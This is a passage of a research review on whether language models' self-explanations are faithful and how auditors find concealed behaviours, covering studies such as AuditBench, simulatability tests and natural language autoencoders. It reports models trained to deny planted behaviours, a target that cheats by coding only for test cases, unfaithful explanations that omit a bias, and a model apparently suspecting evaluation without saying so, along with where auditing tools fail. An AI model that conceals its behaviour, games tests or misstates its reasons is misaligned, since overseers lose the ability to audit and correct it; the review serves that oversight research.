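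When the model wrote its own explanations, the filler tokens metric scored close to chance on all four tasks, and paraphrasing did best overall, with scores from 0.510 to 0.670. Zaman and Srivastava found that these explanations often failed to reflect the edits on the analogy and object-counting tasks, so the labels are less certain. They report no statistically significant differences between the two kinds of explanation, and they make a similar claim about the editing methods on tasks other than fact-checking. Even so, filler tokens did clearly better than chance only on explanations that no model wrote, and in all of those cases except analogies with MEMIT, the prompt had just stated the relevant facts.

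### An edited fact and a trained rule

Pando's planted rules are much more firmly established in the model than in-context edits are. Zhong and colleagues trained each rule into the weights with 100,000 examples and discarded any model that didn't follow its rule reliably on new cases. An in-context edit is one or a few sentences, and the perplexity check tests the explanation, not whether the model's answers follow the new fact across many questions.

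*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested how deeply edits of this kind implant new facts. It checked whether a new fact affected the model's answers to related questions several steps away, whether it survived a direct challenge, and whether the model's activations represented it like real knowledge. Simple prompting and methods that edit the weights directly both failed to implant facts deeply. Finetuning on documents written as if the fact were true often succeeded, but not for facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, so a claim such as "Berlin is the capital of France" would probably be hard to implant with any method.

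Causal Diagnosticity, however, only requires the edited fact to determine one answer, and a shallow edit might achieve that without creating a deep belief. Editing also takes far less compute than training hundreds of models, and in-context editing avoids the damage that finetuning did to Pando's models. But nobody has verified that the edited fact determines the answer in each pair.

Pando's models could provide better pairs of explanations, because for any verdict the planted rule supplies a faithful explanation and a distractor rule supplies an unfaithful one. A metric could then score both. Zhong and colleagues used their models only to compare investigators.

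### Testing metrics without editing

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses unedited models. It constructs tasks in which the output shows which intermediate computations must have produced it, and uses this to label the model's own written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The resulting benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled pieces of reasoning from 10 models on 13 tasks.

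Most metrics performed near chance on BonaFide, and they did worse on longer reasoning. The best AUC was 0.70 for whole pieces of reasoning and 0.59 for single steps. Different metrics achieved these scores, and neither did well in the other setting. Unlike diagnosticity, AUC compares explanations of different answers, which is a harder test than choosing between two explanations of the same answer. BonaFide is the stronger evidence against current metrics because it uses reasoning that models actually wrote and doesn't depend on an edit. But it can only cover tasks where the output reveals the computation, so it can't show how a metric would handle a case like the car adviser's verdict, where a bare yes is compatible with almost any reason.

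Other work compares metrics with human judgements. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used the expert labels from *FaithCoT-Bench*. When the model's answer was correct, the metrics had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. When the answer was wrong, as it was for 69% of the reasoning that the experts had labelled unfaithful, no metric was detectably better than chance. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696, as good as any of the metrics. A language model acting as a judge did better, at 0.782. However, if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness by reading, the judge may only have learned what looks unfaithful to a person.

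Researchers still use corruption tests to audit current systems. Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* applies them to eleven frontier models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) recommends them alongside other tools, after finding that other metrics often rate reasoning as faithful when a popular test marks it unfaithful for not mentioning a hint in the prompt. In some models, this happened more than half the time. Without known labels, that disagreement can't show which metric is right, and the results on edited models and BonaFide give little reason to assume the corruption tests are.

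## Predicting unmodified models from their explanations

An ordinary model has no planted rule or edited fact to compare its explanations with, but researchers can still test whether those explanations help someone predict its other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this with 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, aiming to replace an older test that adds a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and checks whether the model admits that the hint changed its answer. Newer models mostly ignore these hints, so the older test has little to detect, and Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

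### An observer with and without the explanation

The questions come from seven public datasets. Six of them describe people and ask for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh poses moral dilemmas about whether a car should swerve. Each test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a closely related question from the same dataset. In the six datasets about people, it differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
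3. An observer, which is another language model, sees both questions and the model's first answer. It predicts the model's second answer.
4. The observer makes another prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual second answer.

They used 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five observers. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

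NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the observers' accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%:

NSG = (0.8144 − 0.7118) ÷ (1 − 0.7118) = 0.1026 ÷ 0.2882 = 0.356, or 35.6%

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. No model could reach 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%, and the score with its explanations was a little under half of that maximum.

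Some failures don't show in the averages. Scores by dataset ranged from 42.8% on the diabetes questions to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means its explanations made the observers' predictions worse.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in 6% to 9% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car went straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. Its explanation said that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal, and did not mention gender. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

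The rate probably overstates how often explanations mislead, because it includes cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway and cases where the model's answers vary. On the income questions, wrong predictions were no more common when the person's race, sex or age changed, so the results showed no sign that the explanations left out a social bias.

Much of the gain may come from observers less often predicting a different answer when the model's answer stayed the same. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. If about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same, this reduction alone would account for at least three-quarters of each observer's gain. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer seem well founded, without showing what would change the model's answer.

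### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for each family's three best models.

| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
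| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations worked better in every family, by more than the noise. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the related question, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Claude's.

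This result is weak evidence for Mayne and colleagues' claim that the models have privileged self-knowledge, which an outsider couldn't work out from the models' inputs and outputs. Borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model. Even in the GPT-5 family, where the difference was largest, a model's own explanations improved accuracy by only about one percentage point more than borrowed ones.

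Each outsider also explained its own answer rather than the other model's, without having seen any of the other model's decisions. In Pando, by contrast, GPT-5.1 studies ten of a model's decisions before it proposes a rule. An outsider that had seen such decisions might have matched the models' own explanations, so the experiment can't show that those explanations contained information an outsider couldn't get.

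As with the planted preferences, the advantage could come from facts that a model learned about itself during training, without introspection. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their summary of the paper.

### ALMANACS, an earlier comparison with no gain

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) had already compared models' own explanations with white-box methods and found that neither reliably helped an observer predict a model's behavior. The benchmark covers 12 topics related to safety, such as hiring decisions, harmful requests and power seeking. Each topic has 15 scenarios, each with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so an observer can't succeed just by recalling similar cases.

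The observer, GPT-4, predicts the probability that a model will answer yes to a new question. It receives the model's answers to ten similar questions, with an explanation of each, but no explanation for the new one. This is close to Pando's design, except that nobody knows the true rule. The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities for two small models, where lower is better.

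| What GPT-4 saw besides the ten answers | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion weights | Vicuna, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The model's own explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Similar questions with different answers | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The words with the most attention in the last layer | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The words with the highest integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Integrated gradients add up a word's gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text.

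To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model it was predicting with a simple formula, a weighted sum of five numbers, one for each blank. The divergence of GPT-4's predictions fell from 0.54 without help to 0.30 with a vague description of the formula and 0.16 with the exact weights, so GPT-4 can use a good explanation.

However, the check was easier to pass than the real test. GPT-4 predicted the formula badly without help, which left room for a much larger improvement than the 0.08 to 0.10 it achieved on the language models. The descriptions also covered the whole formula, while a model's explanation covers one answer. Pando is a better comparison because its faithful explanations also describe single decisions, and they clearly helped GPT-5.1.

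Mills and colleagues also hired ten people to make the same kind of prediction on a sample of the questions. No method clearly helped them overall either, although some explanations helped with the questions about hiring.

### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is that GPT-4 already had ten of the model's answers, while the observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had only one. In Pando, the methods' advantages also shrank as the investigator saw more cases.

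In the newer study, the observer also had to predict a case almost identical to the one explained. NSG fell steadily as the researchers let the two questions differ in more features, up to five. ALMANACS tests its observer on unseen phrases, so an explanation has to apply more widely to be useful.

The models in ALMANACS were also older and presumably worse at explaining themselves. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, is smaller than both ALMANACS models and still had a positive score. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them doesn't reveal which difference matters most.

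Integrated gradients failed in ALMANACS, although gradients helped in Pando, which used named fields and random rules. Differences between the benchmarks may explain this. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 received a list of the 25 highest-scoring words in a longer scenario, and even without that list it could often guess how a model would react to a harmful request.

### Does better prediction mean a more faithful explanation?

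Mills and colleagues argue that a totally faithful and complete explanation would let an observer predict the model accurately. The argument requires both properties. Suppose the car adviser buys any car that is in good condition or costs less than $1,000. It accepts a car and explains that the car is in good condition. This is true, but an observer who relied on it would expect the adviser to reject a $900 car in bad condition. The wrong prediction would count against the explanation, which was faithful but incomplete.

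The score depends on the observer as well as the explanation, so a complete and faithful explanation can also score zero if the observer could already guess the answer. Among the five observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, a better predictor, rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that observers can also score well without using the explanations. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, which sort texts by topic, emotion or the writer's profession. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, an observer told only the category names scored over 70%, because it made many of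 the same mistakes as the classifier.

Adding explanations changed few of these predictions. The explanations may have contained little information, or the observers may have found it easier to do the classification themselves. Poché and colleagues favour the second possibility but can't rule out the first. Their finding makes it hard to conclude from a null result like the one in ALMANACS that the explanations were uninformative.

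Poché and colleagues then hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that the observers would have to use the explanations. An "explanation" that simply gave the name of the predicted category now scored higher than every real method. It revealed what the labels meant, which shows that an explanation can improve prediction without describing how the classifier makes its decisions.

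In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models pairs of questions about the same passage. They measured how much a model's explanation of its first answer helped GPT-5 mini predict the model's second answer exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
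| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Changing the passage revealed which sentences and words were influential, so these methods are also black-box. The models' reasoning helped most, but much of the benefit was not specific to the model that produced it. Llama 3's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage.

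Real data also makes it easier for a false explanation to predict well, because features such as low pay and junior positions usually occur together. Pando prevents this by using random fields. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead uses existing records to avoid unrealistic cases, such as medically inconsistent patients.

The choice of related questions therefore affects what a prediction test measures. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the questions.

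### Longer explanations and scores that can be gamed

Counterfactual tests, which insert a word into the input, avoid some of these problems, but their scores depend on how much the model writes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 75 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if a model can score α even when its mentions of inserted words are unrelated to the words' influence. The original counterfactual test is 1-gameable, because a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in its explanation. If the metric is the correlation between mentions and influence, a model can't score above 0 with unrelated mentions. Siegel and colleagues also propose the phi-CCT, a simpler version of their earlier correlation metric that records only whether the answer changed and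 so doesn't need the model's probabilities.

The correlation still gives short explanations an advantage when influential words are rare. Suppose a model's short explanations mention 40% of the influential words and 10% of the others, while its long ones mention 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points in both cases. If only 1.4% of the inserted words change the answer, as Siegel and colleagues found for Qwen 2.5 72B on one task, the phi-CCT is 0.12 for the short explanations and 0.07 for the long ones. The long explanations score lower because mentioning more irrelevant words reduces the correlation by more than mentioning more influential words raises it.

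Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths. They plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and score the model by the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. Larger models scored higher within each family. The prediction study found no such trend among the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, though it measured something broader than whether an explanation mentions a single word.

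These tasks gave models no reason to hide anything, so the trend may not hold when people would disapprove of the true reason. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such scores could learn tricks, such as mentioning only adjectives and adverbs because those are the kinds of words the test inserts.

### Training without knowing the true reasons

Plunkett and colleagues could train models on accurate reports because they had planted the preferences. Without planted preferences, researchers have to get the training signal from the model's own behaviour.

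Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built "pseudo-faithful" explanations for this purpose. They replaced each word w of an input x with a redaction mark and measured how far the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Doi and colleagues used the word with the greatest influence as the target explanation. They trained two Tulu 2 models, which are based on Llama 2, in three styles of explanation: naming the word, redacting it, or replacing it to reverse the answer. An explanation passed the test if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer.

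| Larger model, judging whether posts are positive or negative | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Names the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redacts the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replaces the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training improved most results on the three tasks. Training on the correct answers instead produced no consistent improvement, so the improvement did not come from practice at the task. Training in one style often improved the others too, but improvements carried over reliably to new tasks only when the model named the word.

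The low scores partly reflect the test. Removing a single word often isn't enough to change an answer, so even the target explanations for naming a word passed only about 30% of the time in this model. A model could correctly name the most influential word and still fail. Doi and colleagues do not establish whether the trained explanations would help anyone predict the model.

Cheah and colleagues, who rewarded models for mentioning a word if and only if it changed the answer, got phi-CCT scores of 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B when they inserted random words. When they inserted a user's opinion about the answer, the scores were 0.664 and 0.607. They report the same pair of scores for models trained only to predict influence, so one pair may be a mistake.

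The models learned to disclose mainly the kind of influence they had trained on. Training on random words raised Llama's score for user opinions only to 0.178, and Qwen showed no such transfer. The explanations also became shorter, so they are less likely to mention an irrelevant word but may omit useful context. Cheah and colleagues add that they determined which insertions mattered before training. If the model's decisions later shifted to match those labels, its score would rise without its explanations becoming more honest.

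*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model's reasoning when it helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. After this training, detection of hints that had influenced the answer improved by 35 points, but predictions on general related questions improved by only 2. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Models apparently learned to report a familiar kind of influence much more easily than to explain their decisions in general.

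*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write rules for when it refuses requests, rewarding rules that matched its actual responses. An outside model's success at predicting refusals from these rules rose from 36% to 92%. The paper also trained the model in the other direction, rewarding responses that followed the stated rules. This made the rules more accurate by changing the model's behaviour to fit them, and its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

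## Auditing models trained to conceal a behaviour

In Pando, an investigator knows in advance that the model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields. Someone checking a new chatbot for hidden problems knows much less, because the problem could be flattery, faked test results or loyalty to a foreign government. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this more open-ended task. An investigating agent, a language model that can chat with a target model and use other tools, has to find a planted behaviour that the target is trained not to admit.

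### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

The targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 behaviours. Flattery and a few others show up in almost any conversation, but some appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

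Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through invented documents that described the assistant's behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gives four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

Without the training against confession, many targets would have been too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents originally disclosed their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations in response to about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. The models trained on conversations had seen examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it, so their original 9% rate suggests, like the results on planted preferences, that models can sometimes report what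 finetuning has taught them.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It can always write instructions for the target and hold conversations with it. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also gets one extra tool:

- Four black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the target. The agent can prefill the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), have it continue plain text outside any conversation (text completion), or read 50 conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program.
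- Three scaffolded tools do more of the work for prefill, user sampling and text completion. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all the target's responses.
- Five white-box tools use the target's activations. They are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and two kinds of steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the target writes. One steering vector pushes the target towards honesty, and the other towards the replies that prefill tends to produce.

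The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses. Another language model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each configuration gets 896 runs, 16 on each target, but these cover only 14 behaviours. Wrong guesses aren't penalised, so the success rate doesn't show how often an agent would flag a harmless model.

### Questioning did best

The table shows how often the agent found the behaviour, averaged over all 56 models.

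| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefill | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefill, user sampling or text completion without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

No white-box tool came close to the scaffolded ones. Whether white-box tools helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

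| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with the five white-box tools, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | milder | less than 1 |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 |

These averages include honesty steering, which made the agent worse on every type of target. On the easiest type, in the first row, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat alone, finding the behaviour in about 51% of runs. Scaffolded text completion found it in 86.6% of runs on the same models.

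The last two rows are more surprising because white-box tools gained no advantage on the hardest targets, even though the researchers trained the models to resist questions, not to hide anything from tools that read activations. Questioning also had little success on these targets. On the models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

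Text completion scored highly partly because of how the target models were trained. A model trained on documents that describe an assistant's behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues plain text. An auditor couldn't rely on this if the model had learned its behaviour another way.

### Finding evidence and using it

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

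They measured the evidence from the tools separately from the investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only a tool's output and made ten guesses at the concealed behaviour. In another, a stronger model that knew the right answer judged whether each piece of output pointed towards it. The second test makes the tools look better, since a clue is much easier to recognise once the answer is known.

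In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding avoids these mistakes because the helper model chooses the inputs.

A tool can also draw the agent away from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the model that gives in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering often made targets confess to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. Confessions are self-explanations too, and steering a model towards honesty evidently did not make them faithful.

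In other runs, the agents saw the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating. The agents misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries described another target growing more enthusiastic over a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agents took it for flattery.

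The gap did not appear for every target. One target is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of scaffolded prefill and scaffolded text completion. The autoencoder features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this target, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so the tools may work less well on a new model.

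Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger investigator would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so AuditBench's scores measure how well the tools work when one fairly weak agent uses them.

### Equal questions or unlimited questions

Zhong, Pando's lead author, objects that AuditBench gives black-box tools a much larger budget. Petri had run about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target and kept the 50 most suspicious. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools covered only activations from 50 generic prompts, which the agent could not change. If a model behaves oddly only towards Anthropic researchers, its activations on a generic prompt may contain little sign of it.

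The scaffolded tools are a better example of an unfair advantage than Petri, because agents did worse with Petri than without it. The scaffolded tools get text from the target in the same three ways as the unscaffolded tools, which did no better than chat, so their advantage must come from more and better prompts. None of the 13 configurations gives a white-box tool the same help, which would mean a helper model choosing 100 varied prompts and the tool reading the activations on each. Without that comparison, AuditBench can't show how much of the scaffolded tools' lead comes from the prompts alone.

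The reply is that prompts are cheap, so real auditors can ask as many questions as they like and would not stop just to make a comparison fair. Zhong accepts that an unrestricted comparison may be justified for practical purposes. A fixed limit would also create a problem, because the result would depend on how cleverly each investigator used their questions.

Both positions are reasonable because the benchmarks hold different things equal.

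| | Pando | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator must | predict the model's next decisions | name the behaviour in ten guesses |
| It knows beforehand | the ten fields and the type of decision | only that there is a behaviour to find |
| Held equal | the ten known cases | chat access and the length of the agent's own writing |
| Free to vary | the method's output | the number and choice of prompts, and the computing cost |
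| What the target says about itself | faithful, absent or unfaithful, as the researchers chose | trained not to admit the behaviour |

Zhong and colleagues test whether a method reveals anything beyond what an investigator could learn from the same observations without it. AuditBench tests which tool an auditor should use today. A white-box method could add information to a fixed set of observations and still not be the best tool, if asking the model a few more questions would reveal the same thing. This is plausible for gradient methods, which did best in Pando but whose lead shrank as the investigator saw more cases. AuditBench doesn't test this, because none of its five white-box tools measures how sensitive an answer is to each part of the input.

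Wang and colleagues used a design between the two. They audited 163 versions of their medical models, which have biases about a patient's sex, age or race. Every auditor started with the same ten answers from the model and then had 15 turns to investigate. Each use of a white-box tool counted as two turns. On the race bias, auditors did better with any of the three white-box tools than with questioning alone. On the age bias, honesty steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

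Wang and colleagues also measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used the bias when the bias had determined its answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of auditors who could only ask questions. Nobody had trained these models to reveal or hide anything in their reasoning, so the result supports, in a more natural setting, Pando's main finding that questioning works well when models give their real reasons.

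### The same behaviour, trained in seven ways

The differences between AuditBench's four types of target suggest that a tool's score may depend as much on how the target was trained as on the tool. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026 and revised in October. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters.

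The models were trained in seven ways. Three methods finetune a finished model: one on example conversations, one on documents that describe the behaviour, and one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Three more do the same with an equal amount of unrelated text mixed in. The seventh, integrated training, repeats a stage of the original model's training with some of the data changed to favour the behaviour. This is the closest of the seven to how a model might acquire an unwanted behaviour by accident, and it was possible because the developers of OLMo 2, one of the base models, had published all their training data.

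A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to catch. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until the model versions for each behaviour showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of the integrated version. AuditBench did not control for this, so some of the differences between its targets could reflect how strongly they show their behaviours.

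The tools were activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In the main tests, the researchers applied each tool to the difference between the finetuned model's activations and those of the original. Even with the behaviours matched, detection varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the behaviour and sometimes with the base model. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on every behaviour, although the logit lens did better on the integrated model that prefers Italian food.

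Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the replies of one that already has the behaviour. The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
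| Distilled, average | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest this may be because ordinary finetuning data has an unnatural style that leaves a recognisable mark on the activations. A distilled model learns from another model's normal replies, so it doesn't acquire the mark.

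Some details of training mattered less than expected. Changing the order of the training data made little difference to detection, though the researchers checked this only on the cake models, where the tools did poorly anyway. Earlier work had recommended mixing in unrelated text to make detection harder, but this clearly worked in only two of eight comparisons with activation oracles, and in two others it made detection easier.

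The models are small and the behaviours trivial, so the exact figures won't apply to larger systems. Two models that show a behaviour equally often may still differ in other ways. But the spread is so large that a tool's score on models trained in one way is a poor guide to its score on models trained in another.

### Do planted models resemble ordinary ones?

Every result that relies on finetuned models has this weakness, including Pando's. Zhong and colleagues trained all 720 models with the same method. Averaging over that many models removes the noise from individual rules, but not an error that the method causes in all of them.

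If finetuning leaves an obvious mark, white-box tools will look better than they would on a model that acquired the behaviour gradually, but if it damages the model, they may look worse. Wang and colleagues tested 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). This seems to conflict with the finding that integrated and distilled models are harder to read, since these should be the more natural ones. Both findings can be true, because a model can keep its abilities and still carry a mark from its training data.

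Wang and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in medical models with better medical accuracy, but less about the sex bias in those with better conversational ability. An auditor therefore can't correct a score from damaged models just by adjusting it upwards.

Comparing methods on the same models is more reliable than taking each method's score on its own, since the training affects both methods. But a change in training can still help one tool more than another, as it did for the logit lens in Pando. The same problem affects self-explanations, as Atkinson and colleagues showed by varying which layers they finetuned.

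Better training can reduce the damage. A finetuned model with low-rank adaptation multiplies by W + BA, and Wang and colleagues weakened the addition by a factor q:

W + qBA

The model is fully finetuned at q = 1 and is the original at q = 0. For one medical model, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while bringing the model closer to the original in other respects. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the test. The researchers recommend adjusting q along with preference training. They advise against adding general conversations to the training data, which made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

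A harder problem arises when a model acquires a behaviour during its main training, because there may be no otherwise identical model without it to compare with. The strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery* came from making such a comparison, by subtracting the original model's activations, and the tools generally did worse without this step. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours which emerge naturally may be spread more widely through a model than those from narrow finetuning, which would make them harder to find.

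The concealment is also artificial, because researchers trained AuditBench's models to do it. An ordinary model may give a false reason because it has no access to the true one, and a more capable model might conceal something deliberately and adapt to the auditor's questions. Success on AuditBench is only indirect evidence that an audit would work in either case.

### Turning activations into text

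Lists of features and tokens are hard for an agent to interpret, so several groups have built tools that describe activations in sentences. Activation oracles, one such tool, were among the two best white-box tools in AuditBench, where they beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* shows how much their success depends on the target model's training.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, instead checks its descriptions by trying to rebuild the original activations from them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make two further copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so no one has to supply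 correct descriptions.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive known to the researchers. The motive causes dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor has to find the single cause behind them. In earlier tests, white-box tools had helped auditors by leading them to the training data responsible. Without access to that data, auditors using the new tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools. This is good evidence that the tool's descriptions contain useful information, since answers could be checked against the known motive and the other tools nearly always failed. But auditors using the new tool still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts, and the test used only one finetuned model, which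 limits what it can show.

The descriptions can themselves be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. In principle, the two copies could learn wording that helps to rebuild an activation but misleads a human reader. Anthropic found that the tool's output sometimes includes details that aren't in the text, such as a phrase about a white jacket. Readers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

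One auditing tool describes a model's activations in text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions suggested in 16% of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never wrote this down. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations. This difference makes the descriptions more believable, but nobody knows how often Claude actually suspected a test. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also uses a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

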